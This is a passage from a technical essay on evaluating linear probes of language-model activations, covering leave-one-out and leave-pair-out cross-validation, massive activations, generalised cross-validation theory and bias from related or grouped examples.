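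Exactly stratified folds hold out the same mix of classes every time. For example, 20 positives and 20 negatives can be split into 20 folds with one example of each class. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, folds of two gave an average AUROC of 0.50 on balanced random data. Folds of five also gave 0.50 when 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels were positive. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, a fold of five cannot match the class ratio, and the AUROCs were all below 0.45. Standard software makes "stratified" folds only as equal as the class counts allow, so the researcher has to check that the number of folds divides both counts. Larger folds also bring back the bias from smaller training sets.

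**Leave-pair-out** holds out one positive and one negative example, trains the probe on the rest and checks whether the positive scores higher. The estimate is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Both scores come from the same probe, so the intercept cancels. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* reports that leave-pair-out is almost unbiased for AUROC and has variance as low as the best alternatives. Geroldinger and colleagues also recommend it, along with repeated five-fold cross-validation and two bootstrap methods, which performed too similarly in their simulations to tell apart.

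The number of refits is the product of the two class counts. For 50 positives and 50 negatives it is 2,500. At the speed assumed earlier for exact refitting, this takes about 2.5 seconds for a logistic probe, but 250 of each class would take about two hours. A ridge probe needs no refits at all. With G for $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and **1** for a column of ones, an unpenalised intercept changes the matrix in the earlier shortcut to

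$$M = G - \frac{G\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top G}{\mathbf{1}^\top G \mathbf{1}}$$

The held-out residuals for a pair are the inverse of the corresponding 2-by-2 block of M, multiplied by the two matching entries of My. The same formula gives rebalanced leave-one-out. Averaging over every possible extra example then takes little compute and removes the random noise.

Leave-pair-out does not produce a single ranking of all the examples, which a researcher needs to draw the ROC curve or choose an alarm threshold. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this with a tournament, in which they hold out every pair, including pairs from the same class, and score each example by the number of comparisons it wins. This takes 4,950 refits for 100 examples. If small changes to the training set alter the probe a lot, the results can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In their experiments,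 the tournament estimated AUROC as reliably as plain leave-pair-out.

Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results also avoids the bias, even if the folds are not stratified, but every fold must contain both classes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probes on language models, chose its probe settings by this average, using leave-two-out for 4 to 12 examples and six folds for 13 to 128. Montoya Perez and colleagues warn that such averages vary a lot in small datasets.

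Austin and colleagues advise against another fix, which is to rescale each held-out score by the mean and standard deviation of the same probe's training scores. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem found that rescaling worked for logistic regression on random data but raised the AUROC of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier above 0.5, and above 0.8 when the classes were very unbalanced. That classifier outputs only zeros and ones, so most of its predictions are tied. Rescaling breaks the ties using the average training label, which reveals the held-out label. A linear probe's scores are rarely tied, and subtracting the average training score cancels the intercept. The danger is therefore much smaller for probes, but the other remedies do not depend on the type of classifier.

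### Language-model probes far below 50%

Some probes scored below chance in the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, which examines whether language models encode the "exclusive or" of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. The post's author trained logistic probes on activations from LLaMA-2-13B, which have 5,120 features, and also ran the probes on a control copy of the model with shuffled weights. The data were about 1,500 statements on the locations of cities and about 1,500 negated ones, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Commenters asked how some of the accuracies could be far below 50%.

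Distributional bias in the overall class shares is too weak to explain this. If half of the 3,000 statements are true, a random split leaves the 600 test statements within a couple of percentage points of balance. A probe that always predicted the majority class of its training set would score about 48.5% on average.

The author explains the below-chance score by applying the same arithmetic to small groups of statements. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the training set gets more true statements than false ones, the test set must get more false than true. A probe that learns the majority label for India from the training statements will then be wrong on most of the test statements. With eight training statements, two test statements and ties broken at random, its expected accuracy on this group is only 28%. Parker and colleagues warned in 2007 that hidden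 subclasses could cause a similar bias even in stratified cross-validation.

This is probably the right explanation, but the follow-up experiment does not confirm it, because it changed both the number of examples and the kind of text. It used 10,000 inputs of randomly generated text to check that the very low accuracies would not appear in a larger dataset. The original data also paired statements with negations that have the opposite label, and such contrast pairs can push accuracy below chance on their own. Rebalancing the two classes would not have fixed either problem, because the imbalance is within groups of related statements.

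## Do language-model activations satisfy the assumptions about features?

Some language-model activations do not satisfy the assumptions. The theorem by Rahnama Rad and colleagues assumes that no single direction dominates the variance of the activations, but in the middle layers of several language models, one or two directions account for at least half of the variance. This makes the proved bound useless but probably does little harm to the leave-one-out estimate itself. Rare extreme activations and activation vectors of very unequal length are more likely to make the estimate inaccurate.

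If the examples are independent, the leave-one-out estimate is right on average for a probe trained on n − 1 examples, whatever the features look like. Unusual features can only make the estimate vary more between datasets, or make the final probe differ more from the probes trained with one example left out.

### Variance in the leading directions

If the features are scaled to a total variance of p, ρ is p times the leading direction's share of the variance. With 4,096 independent features, each direction holds 0.024% of the variance, so ρ is 1.

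In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured how concentrated the variance of activations is in 25 language models. They recorded the activation at a chosen word in each sentence, at every layer, and counted the principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by variance) needed to reach between 50% and 95% of the variance. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two components were enough to reach 50% to 90%, and the variance spread out again in the last few layers. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B needed hundreds of components at every depth.

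If two components hold half of the variance, the larger one holds at least a quarter. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 features, so ρ in its middle layers would be at least about 1,000. For the other group of models, the component count does not determine ρ, because a model that needs 100 components to reach half of the variance could have 1% or 20% of the variance in its largest component.

A researcher can estimate ρ without labels, but 100 examples are too few to estimate a small ρ accurately. With 4,096 independent features, the leading component of 100 examples accounts for about 1.3% of their variance by chance, which would give an estimate of 55 when the true value is 1. A few thousand unlabelled texts give a much better estimate.

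### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Li and Subramani found that the variance collapsed in layers with extremely large activations. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Language models produce two kinds of extreme value, and the kind present in a probe's input depends on which token the activations come from.

A massive activation is the value of one feature at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. A short input to LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 activations in a layer, at most four of them massive. The massive activations appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

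An outlier dimension is a feature that is large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none carried massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) traced outlier dimensions to the model's normalisation steps, which rescale each feature, and massive activations to the feed-forward network of an early layer.

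A probe can therefore encounter outlier dimensions at almost any token, whereas massive activations occur only at particular ones:

| Model | Largest activation | Tokens with massive activations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 301 | First token | Raman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 450 | First token | Raman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,178 | First token | Raman and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | First token | Sun and colleagues |
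| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | First token; first full stop or newline | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | First token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" | Sun and colleagues |

The position of the largest activations is not always predictable from the architecture. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that they do not always occur at the first token. The features involved also depend on the random training seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m had none of their top three features in common. Within a trained model, however, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so a researcher needs to locate them only once per model.

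A probe on the last token of a long text usually avoids massive activations, but a probe on short statements may not. In LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation appears at the first full stop, which is the last token of "Paris is in France." If only some of the statements end with a full stop, the difference between those with and without one will dominate the variance.

An average over all tokens always includes the first token, which has a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B. That activation adds about 51 to one feature's average in a 50-token text but only about 26 in a 100-token text, while a typical activation is about 0.2. As a result, the leading direction mostly reflects text length. Leaving the affected tokens out of the average avoids this.

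The collapse that Li and Subramani measured may also come largely from first tokens. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia do not normally insert a special start token, so the first word of a sentence occupies the position with the massive activations. Llama's tokenizer does insert one. That would explain why Llama's largest activation at any word was only 30 to 40, while Raman and colleagues found about 300 at the first token of a closely related model. A few first words are enough to cause the collapse. If one word in 100 has a value of 8,000 in one feature and the rest are near zero, that feature has a variance of about 630,000. For the other 1,535 features of Qwen2.5-1.5B to match that variance together, each would need a standard deviation of about 20. If this explanation is right, the spectrum for a last-token probe on the same layer would be much more even.

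### What centring and standardising repair

Massive activations vary little from one text to another, so centring removes most of their size. Sun and colleagues measured the two largest across 100 texts. In LLaMA2-7B their means were 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In LLaMA2-13B the means were −1,278 and −788, with standard deviations of 15 and 8.

After centring, the two features can still be large compared with the other features, whose standard deviations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. The next table gives the two features' approximate share of the total for a probe that reads the token where they occur. These shares are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 for every other feature in the 7B model and 0.7 in the 13B model.

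| Preparation | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (share of the mean squared length) | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Centred (share of the variance) | 96% | 10% |
| Centred and standardised (share of the variance) | 0.05% | 0.04% |

Standardising prevents any single feature from dominating, including outlier dimensions and features with massive activations, but it cannot remove a direction that many features share. If the leading direction accounts for a share s of the variance of the standardised features, the root mean square correlation between features must be at least s. A share of 30% therefore requires typical correlations of about 0.3, which is plausible if the texts come from a few distinct topics or formats.

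Standardising can also hide a rare extreme value from leave-one-out. Suppose one of 100 examples has a value of 2,557 in some feature, while the other 99 are near zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature's standard deviation across all 100 examples is 254, so the extreme example gets a standardised value of 9.95, which is the maximum possible for 100 examples ($\sqrt{n-1}$). If the mean and standard deviation are computed from only the other 99 examples, its standardised value is about 5,100.

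A refit that leaves out the extreme example should use the second scaling, because a researcher whose sample contained no such text would have used it. The fast ridge formula keeps the first scaling, which makes the example look harmless. Gao and colleagues avoid this kind of leakage by computing means and standard deviations from the training examples only. Doing the same in leave-one-out means recomputing them for every refit.

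### Why a dominant direction hurts the bound more than the estimate

If one direction holds 30% of the variance of 4,096 standardised features, ρ is about 1,200. The leading term of the published bound contains ρ², so it is about 1.5 million times as large as for independent features. The tightened bound described earlier removes an unnecessary factor of ρ, but the term is still about 1,200 times as large. For the strongly penalised logistic probe with 100 examples and C = 0.001, the tightened bound on the mean squared gap rises from 0.019 to about 23, which allows a typical gap of almost 5 in the log loss.

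The bound is so large because its proof ignores the curvature that the data add. For a ridge probe with 100 examples and λ = 1,000, the remaining examples contribute a curvature of about 123,000 along a direction with a variance of 1,200, compared with 1,000 from the penalty.

Suppose two examples have activations one standard deviation from the mean along this direction. If the curvature came only from the penalty, removing the first example could change the second's score by about 120% of the first's held-out residual. When the data's curvature is included, the change is about 1%. For a logistic probe, the data contribute at most a quarter as much curvature, and less when the probe fits the examples confidently. If the probe is strongly penalised, the data still contribute far more curvature than the penalty does.

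Dimension-free ridge theory takes this curvature into account. It predicts the error of ridge regression from the variances along all the directions, without assuming a fixed ratio of p to n or a limit on the largest variance. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, build their analysis on an effective penalty κ. With $s_j$ for the variance along direction j, κ is the positive solution of

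$$1 = \frac{\lambda}{n\kappa} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\kappa}$$

Each term $s_j/(s_j+\kappa)$ lies between zero and one and measures how fully the probe uses direction j. Their sum is the probe's effective dimension. The theory predicts that the out-of-sample error is $(n\kappa/\lambda)^2$ times the training error. For 100 examples, 4,096 standardised features and λ = 1,000, the two approaches give very different pictures of a dominant direction:

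| | Independent features | One direction with 30% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1 | 1,229 |
| Tightened bound on the squared gap (logistic probe) | 0.019 | 23 |
| Effective dimension (ridge probe) | 80 | 74 |
| Predicted ratio of out-of-sample to training error (ridge probe) | 25 | 15 |

The dominant direction accounts for only 0.97 of the 74 effective dimensions. One well-spread coordinate is easy to estimate from 100 examples, and the probe has less variance in the other directions with which to fit noise. A dominant direction therefore makes this ridge probe slightly simpler.

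### The local Marchenko–Pastur condition

Wei and colleagues use the theory to explain when GCV is accurate. In place of a limit on the largest eigenvalue, they assume a local Marchenko–Pastur law, which says that the sample behaves as κ predicts in two respects. The first concerns the average leverage:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n} \approx \frac{\lambda}{n\kappa}$$

This is the quantity by which GCV divides the training residuals, so GCV in effect estimates κ from the data. The second concerns individual directions. Write Σ for the population covariance, $\hat{\Sigma}$ for its sample version and $\tilde{\lambda}$ for λ/n. Then for every fixed direction v, scaled so that the variance of $v^\top x$ is at most one,

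$$v^\top \tilde{\lambda}(\hat{\Sigma}+\tilde{\lambda} I)^{-1} v \;\approx\; v^\top \kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1} v$$

In other words, the fit to one sample shrinks a signal along v by about as much as the population formula predicts. (Wei and colleagues use uncentred second moments, which equal covariances for centred features.)

The condition can hold even when the sample covariance is far from the true one, as it would be with 100 examples and thousands of features. Mathematicians have proved it for activations that are fixed linear mixtures of independent variables, including all Gaussian activations, and expect it to hold more widely. Researchers cannot check it directly on real data because the true covariance is unknown. Wei and colleagues instead tested one of its consequences, that curves computed from samples of different sizes should coincide, and found that they almost did.

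Under this condition, GCV differs from the true error by at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ divided by a rescaled penalty, which is λ/(np) for standardised features. With 100 examples, 4,096 features and λ = 1,000, the bound is about 41 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of at most 1. The theorem allows a dominant direction, but for a small-sample probe its guarantee is no more usable than the bound by Rahnama Rad and colleagues.

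### GCV on the features of image networks

The experiments in the same paper are more informative than its bound. Wei and colleagues tested five pairings of an image dataset with a residual network, four of which used a pretrained network. Most of the experiments used one feature per network parameter, the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. The largest network, ResNet-101, has 44 million parameters. They fitted ridge regression at many sample sizes and penalty strengths, computed GCV from the training data alone, and compared it with the error on test images.

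The correlation between GCV and the true error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. An estimate based on the length of the weight vector, as in many classical bounds, had correlations between −0.48 and −0.79, so it tended to rise when the true error fell. GCV was also accurate in absolute terms, which a high correlation does not guarantee. More than 90% of its estimates were within 0.09 of the true error, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of at most 1. It was slightly less accurate under weak penalties.

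These features almost certainly had dominant directions. For four of the five combinations, Wei and colleagues estimated that the variance of direction j is roughly proportional to $j^{-(1+\gamma)}$, with γ between 0.20 and 0.66. If this held from the first direction on, the leading direction would have between 18% and 47% of the total variance. That is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that GCV can work well when ρ is in the millions.

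An appendix repeats the experiment on last-layer activations, which are much closer to what a probe uses. The last layers have 512 or 2,048 features, and the sample sizes range from fewer examples than features to more. The paper gives plots but no correlations for this case, and says GCV still performs well.

The experiments tested GCV, not leave-one-out, but the result probably carries over for squared error. GCV needs the leverages to be similar, whereas leave-one-out uses each example's own leverage and is nearly unbiased even when the leverages differ. It is less certain that the result carries over from images to text, or to very small samples. The smallest dataset had 2,040 images, and the estimates tended to be more accurate with larger samples. A probe with 100 examples will have a noisier estimate even if its activations satisfy the assumptions just as well.

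### Does probe accuracy follow n/p?

Gao and colleagues tested high-dimensional theory on language-model activations. In the proportional regime with Gaussian features, the accuracy of a logistic probe depends on n and p only through their ratio. The researchers used 12 settings, combining two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), three datasets and two layers. In each setting, they trained probes on six fractions of the data and compared the accuracy on held-out examples with a prediction based on the theory.

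The median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86, and the median linear correlation was 0.90. Gao and colleagues conclude that the ratio of examples to features largely governs accuracy, but the experiment is weak evidence for this, for three reasons:

- The number of features was fixed within each setting, so n/p changed only because n did. Almost any theory predicts that accuracy rises with more examples.
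- Each correlation appears to rest on only six points. With six points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.
- For each setting, the paper reports the penalty strength that gave the highest rank correlation, which makes agreement look better than it would at a penalty chosen in advance. Even so, the rank correlation was below 0.7 in three of the 12 settings.

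A stronger test would vary p separately, for example by projecting the activations onto random subspaces of different dimensions, and check whether probes with the same n/p have the same accuracy. It would still provide little evidence about leave-one-out estimates, since the accuracies came from held-out splits.

### Gaussian universality and where it fails

Many of the theorems, including those on ALO, assume Gaussian features, but real activations are not Gaussian. The results may still apply because of Gaussian universality, which means that in many high-dimensional problems, replacing the features with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance barely changes the error of a penalised linear model. Gao and colleagues use this idea to explain why their Gaussian theory matches trends in real activations.

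Universality is plausible because a probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of features. If no small group of features dominates the sum and the features are not too strongly dependent, the score is close to normally distributed, whatever the distributions of the individual features. The squared length of an activation is also a sum of thousands of terms, so it should vary little. With 4,096 independent Gaussian features, lengths vary by only about 1%. This argument can fail if activations vary widely in length, have heavy tails or form clusters.

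Averaging activations over tokens can give examples feature vectors of unequal length. If the differences between tokens were independent, the centred average for a text with 100 times as many tokens would be a tenth as long. Standardising the features does not make the vectors equally long.

GCV is much more sensitive to this than leave-one-out. Suppose the labels are balanced coin flips and the activations are nearly at right angles, as with 100 examples and 4,096 independent features. Each held-out prediction is then close to zero, so leave-one-out gives a mean squared error close to 1, which is correct. The training residual of example i is about $y_i(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its leverage, so

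$$\mathrm{GCV} \approx \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-h_i)^2}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-h_i)\right)^2}$$

This equals 1 only if all leverages are the same. At λ = 1,000, an activation of normal length has a leverage of 0.80, while one a tenth as long has a leverage of 0.04. If one example in ten is short, GCV is 1.71.

*ROTI-GCV* (2024) shows that GCV can stay biased, however large the sample, when the data are right-rotationally invariant, meaning that rotating the features leaves the distribution of the data matrix unchanged. Gaussian activations multiplied by random lengths are one example. Comparing GCV with exact leave-one-out on the same ridge probe is therefore a way to detect unequal leverages that takes little computation. If the two clearly disagree, the Gaussian theorems describe the data poorly.

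Heavy tails make the leave-one-out estimate itself noisy. The text described earlier has a standardised value of 5,100 in one feature. A weakly penalised probe on 100 examples has weights of about 0.016 per feature, so this feature alone moves the text's held-out score by about 80. If the shift is towards the wrong class, the text has a log loss of about 80 and adds 0.8 to the average over 100 examples, which is more than the whole average loss of 0.69 for a probe that always predicts a probability of one half.

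If one text in 100 has such a value, a sample of 100 will contain none 37% of the time, and leave-one-out will then miss the problem. Another 37% of the time it will contain exactly one, and the estimate can then be far too high, because the refit without that text scales the feature using no such values, while the final probe's scaling includes one. With two or more, every refit's training data include such a value, so the held-out value is only about 10 or less after standardising, and the problem largely disappears. The estimate is still correct on average, but it can be far off for a single dataset. Using classification error limits the effect, because a single example can change it by only one percentage point. Limiting every standardised feature to a fixed range, such as −5 to 5, also helps, as long as the deployed probe applies the same limits.

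**Clustered activations** can have the same covariance as a Gaussian distribution but a very different shape. Suppose the direction with 30% of the variance separates two equally common formats of text. The two clusters then lie about 70 units apart along it, while the texts within each cluster vary by only about 0.8. A Gaussian with the same covariance would have most of its examples in the gap between the clusters. If the label matches the format, a probe on the real activations almost never errs, whereas Gaussian theory predicts mistakes near the boundary.

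Common clusters do not invalidate leave-one-out if the examples are drawn independently, because the held-out examples then come from the same clusters as new texts. A rare cluster has the same effect as a heavy tail, because a small sample may contain no example of it. The next section covers related examples within a cluster, which are a separate problem.

### A direct test on language-model activations

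None of these studies compares leave-one-out with a large held-out set on language-model activations when features outnumber examples. Wei and colleagues tested GCV on image networks, and Gao and colleagues never computed leave-one-out. This comparison would be easy to run, because it needs only one large labelled dataset from which a researcher can draw many small samples.

The 50,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues corrupted to create labels would be enough to check leave-one-out estimates, as long as no sentence appears in both its original and corrupted forms. A researcher could divide 20,000 examples into 200 non-overlapping samples of 100, fit a probe to each, and compare its leave-one-out log loss and error rate with its results on the remaining examples. With 10,000 test examples and a true error rate of 10%, the test error has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 200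 samples, the researcher could estimate the typical gap between the leave-one-out and test results to within about 5% of its value.

The binomial formula predicts a typical gap of about 3.0 points at that error rate, and the cautious multiplier from the earlier section predicts 4.8 points, so the experiment could easily distinguish the two. All the refits for one layer and one penalty would take about 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The researcher could therefore repeat the comparison at every layer, with and without standardising, and for both last-token and averaged activations.

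To test whether the shape of the activations' distribution matters, a researcher could replace the activations in each class with Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance, then repeat the comparison. If the gap stays the same, only the covariance matters and the Gaussian theorems are a fair guide. If the gap is larger for the real activations, heavy tails or clusters are the likely cause. Repeating the experiment without the leading direction would test whether a large ρ harms the estimate or only weakens the proof.

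## What happens when the labelled examples are not independent?

If the labelled texts come in related groups, such as paraphrases of one sentence, leave-one-out tests the probe on one text while the others in its group stay in the training set. The error estimate can then be far below or far above the probe's error on unrelated new texts. The usual remedy is to hold out a whole group at a time.

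### Where related examples come from

Most ways of enlarging a small probe dataset create related examples:

- Sentence templates and contrast pairs. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used twelve template functions to generate 500 arithmetic problems. Each problem has a clean version and one to three versions with a wrong intermediate answer, which gives 1,400 examples. A clean version and its corrupted partner are almost the same text but have opposite labels.
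- Many responses to one prompt. *READER* (2026), a study of how to tell which model wrote a response, collected 100 responses to each of 500 prompts.
- Many tokens from one input. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, obtained 357,008 audio tokens from 4,620 recordings.
- Several questions about one document. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which trains probes to detect wrong answers about financial reports, uses a benchmark with 1,138 questions about 278 documents.
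- Several steps of one task. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) records an activation at each step of an AI agent's work, over 96 tasks.

The consistency theorem by Rahnama Rad and colleagues does not cover dependent examples, because its proof requires each held-out example to be independent of the training set.

### One relative in the training set

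Ridge regression shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that every activation has length one, and that two examples have an inner product of c with each other and zero with all the rest. When the first is left out, its predicted score comes entirely from its partner:

$$x_1^\top \hat{w}_{-1} = \frac{c}{1+\lambda}\, y_2$$

The earlier worked example with three activations was a case of this, with c = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and a held-out prediction of 1/3.

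For an unrelated new text, the same probe predicts zero, so its squared error is 1. Take c = 0.95 and λ = 0.1. If the partner has the same label, the held-out prediction is 0.86 in the right direction and the squared error is only 0.02. If the partner has the opposite label, the prediction is 0.86 in the wrong direction and the squared error is 3.5. In general, if g is the average product of the two labels across many such pairs, the leave-one-out estimate is

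$$1 - \frac{2gc}{1+\lambda} + \frac{c^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

The estimate is too low when g exceeds c/(2(1 + λ)) and too high when g is smaller. It is too high even when the labels are unrelated to the pairing (g = 0), because each example gets a confident prediction from an irrelevant neighbour.

A stronger penalty shrinks the predictions but does not change their signs. The leave-one-out error rate is therefore 0% for same-label pairs and 100% for opposite-label pairs at every penalty strength λ, although the true error rate is 50%.

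Dependence between examples can also make the leave-one-out estimate misleading for a probe that has learned something. The earlier model of a probe with a 10% error rate had 100 examples, 4,096 independent features and a very strong penalty. The table gives calculated error rates for the same model when the examples come in 50 pairs and the noise in the two activations of a pair is correlated. The true error is the error rate on new texts unrelated to any training example.

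| Labels within a pair | Correlation of the noise | True error | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-pair-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.1 | 10.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Same | 0.2 | 11.7% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Same | 0.5 | 14.0% | under 0.1% | 14.2% |
| Opposite | 0.1 | 9.1% | 23% | 9.2% |
| Opposite | 0.2 | 8.1% | 45% | 8.2% |
| Opposite | 0.5 | 4.8% | 98% | 4.9% |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to seriously distort the leave-one-out estimate because the activations have so many dimensions. The partner's noise raises or lowers the held-out score by about 410 (0.1 × 4,096), while the signal from all 99 training examples together adds about 900.

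Contrast pairs lower the probe's true error but make its leave-one-out estimate less accurate. The probe's weights depend on the difference between the two activations in each pair, so the noise they share cancels. At a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the true error from 10% to 4.8%. When leave-one-out removes one member of a pair, the noise in the other no longer cancels. A weak penalty helps a little because the probe then gives intact pairs more weight than the leftover member. At the same correlation, it would lower the leave-one-out error rate from 98% to about 60%.

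Leave-one-out is the form of cross-validation most vulnerable to dependence between examples. When examples come in related pairs, random ten-fold cross-validation puts both members of a pair in the same fold about one time in ten, but leave-one-out always keeps the held-out example's partner in the training set.

### Generalised cross-validation with correlated samples

In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) worked out how ridge regression behaves when examples have arbitrary correlations and n and p grow together. They describe the correlations between examples by an n-by-n matrix Ω, which has ones on its diagonal in the standard case. They assume that the features are Gaussian and that the labels are a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise, which may also be correlated between examples.

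GCV corrects the training error using only the average leverage, which is not enough when examples are correlated. The probe fits the part that relatives have in common more closely than the part that distinguishes them, so the size of the residuals depends on all the eigenvalues of Ω. If the label noise has the same correlations as the activations, the correct relation is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{out}} \approx \frac{n\kappa}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{d_1}{d_1 - d_2} \times \text{training error}, \qquad d_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_i + \tilde{\kappa}}\right)^k$$

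Here κ is the effective penalty from the previous section, adjusted for the correlations, and $\tilde{\kappa}$ is a second effective penalty that acts on the examples instead of the features. The $\omega_i$ are the eigenvalues of Ω, and $d_1$ is the average leverage. When the examples are independent, every $\omega_i$ equals one and the formula reduces to ordinary GCV.

Atanasov and colleagues call the corrected estimator CorrGCV. In simulations where correlations faded over about 100 consecutive examples, it matched the true error, while one of the two simpler estimators they compared it with was too high and the other too low. Only CorrGCV identified the best penalty.

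CorrGCV needs the eigenvalues of Ω but not the feature covariance. For a time series, a researcher can estimate these eigenvalues by assuming that the correlation between two examples depends only on the time between them. A similar approach might work for a probe dataset with known groups. If each group has m examples and every pair within a group has similarity c, Ω has one eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)c per group, and the rest are 1 − c.

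Contrast pairs violate two of the assumptions. The first is that related examples are equally correlated along every feature direction, but the members of a contrast pair are nearly identical except along the direction of the concept. The second is that the label noise is correlated in the same way as the activations, but a contrast pair has similar activations and opposite labels. When the second assumption fails, the training error is no longer proportional to the true error, so no multiplier can correct it unless the researcher knows the noise level.

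A second theorem in the same paper bears directly on leave-one-out, because it concerns a test point that is itself correlated with the training set. Write k for the vector of its correlations with the training examples, and let $\alpha = \Omega^{-1}k$ and $\eta = k^\top \Omega^{-1} k$, which is the share of the test point's variance that the training examples can predict. The expected error on that point is the error on an unrelated point multiplied by

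$$1 - \eta + \tilde{\kappa}^2\, \alpha^\top \Omega\, (\Omega + \tilde{\kappa} I)^{-2} \alpha$$

This factor is below one whenever the test point has relatives, and in practice it is close to 1 − η. A test point with one relative of similarity 0.9 has η = 0.81, so under a weak penalty its expected error is 19% of the error on unrelated data.

In leave-one-out, every held-out example with relatives is a test point of this kind. For two examples that resemble only each other and whose labels are pure noise, the theorem gives the same result as the formula for pairs above with g = c. Replacing GCV with exact leave-one-out therefore does not solve the problem. The error estimate is also guaranteed to be optimistic only if the label noise matches, and pairs with opposite labels make it pessimistic.

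### Leave-one-group-out

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation holds out each group in turn, trains the probe on the other groups and tests it on the held-out one. If the groups are independent, the estimate is right on average for a probe trained on all but one group and tested on a new group. It requires one refit per group, where leave-one-out requires one per example. A ridge probe needs no refits, because the shortcut for holding out several examples at once gives the exact residuals.

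The number of groups then governs the precision. Suppose there are G groups of m examples, the true error rate is e, and errors within a group have correlation a. If different groups' errors are independent, the variance of the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{Gm}\left[1 + (m-1)\,a\right]$$

For 100 labelled examples and a true error rate of 10%, this gives the following standard errors:

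| Groups | Examples per group | Standard error, a = 0.3 | Standard error, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 4.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8 points | 9.5 points |

Adding more examples from the same groups barely reduces the standard error. With ten groups and a = 0.3, increasing the group size from ten to a thousand lowers it from 5.8 points to 5.2. The 50,000 responses in *READER* would be equivalent to about 4,600 independent ones if errors on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, and to only 500 if the responses to each prompt were either all right or all wrong.

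A researcher can estimate the standard error from the spread of error rates between groups, or by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data. The bootstrap has to resample whole groups, as *Confidently Wrong* does with documents, although this makes little difference when the groups are tiny. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, had 67 positive examples about 63 people. The 95% interval for AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 when he resampled people and 0.863 to 0.940 when he resampled single examples.

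One training set in *Before the Choice* has 2,625 examples with 5,376 features each, but the examples come from only 226 families of symbolic decision problems, or about 12 per family. The examples in a family are variants of one problem, with the states renamed, the rules reordered or one branch changed. At an error rate of 20%, the leave-one-family-out estimate would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points if errors on the 2,625 examples were independent, and 2.7 points if the probe always got the members of a family all right or all wrong.

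The study split the data by family and resampled families to compute intervals. Four of its auxiliary probes scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the training families but only 0.24 to 0.31 on unseen ones, where chance is 0.17. Part of that gap is ordinary overfitting. The study did not try a random split, so we can't tell how much of the gap one would have hidden.

Pairs also complicate the choice of a chance level. *Before the Choice* at first counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both members right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But the two members have different correct answers, so a probe with no information about the correct answer gets both right half the time if it always gives them opposite answers. In a simulation of such probes, the original test gave a false positive every time. The study switched to accuracy on single examples with a significance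 test at the level of families, which lowered the false-positive rate to about 2%.

Removing a whole group can also make distributional bias worse. If all m members of a group have the same label, removing the group shifts the average training label about m times as much as removing one example. With 100 examples in groups of ten and balanced labels of ±1, the average is 0.22 lower when the held-out group is positive than when it is negative, compared with 0.02 for single examples. Contrast pairs avoid this because each pair contains one example of each class. For other groups, *Confidently Wrong* and Rahul and colleagues use folds that keep groups whole and balance the classes as far as possible.

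### Random and grouped splits compared

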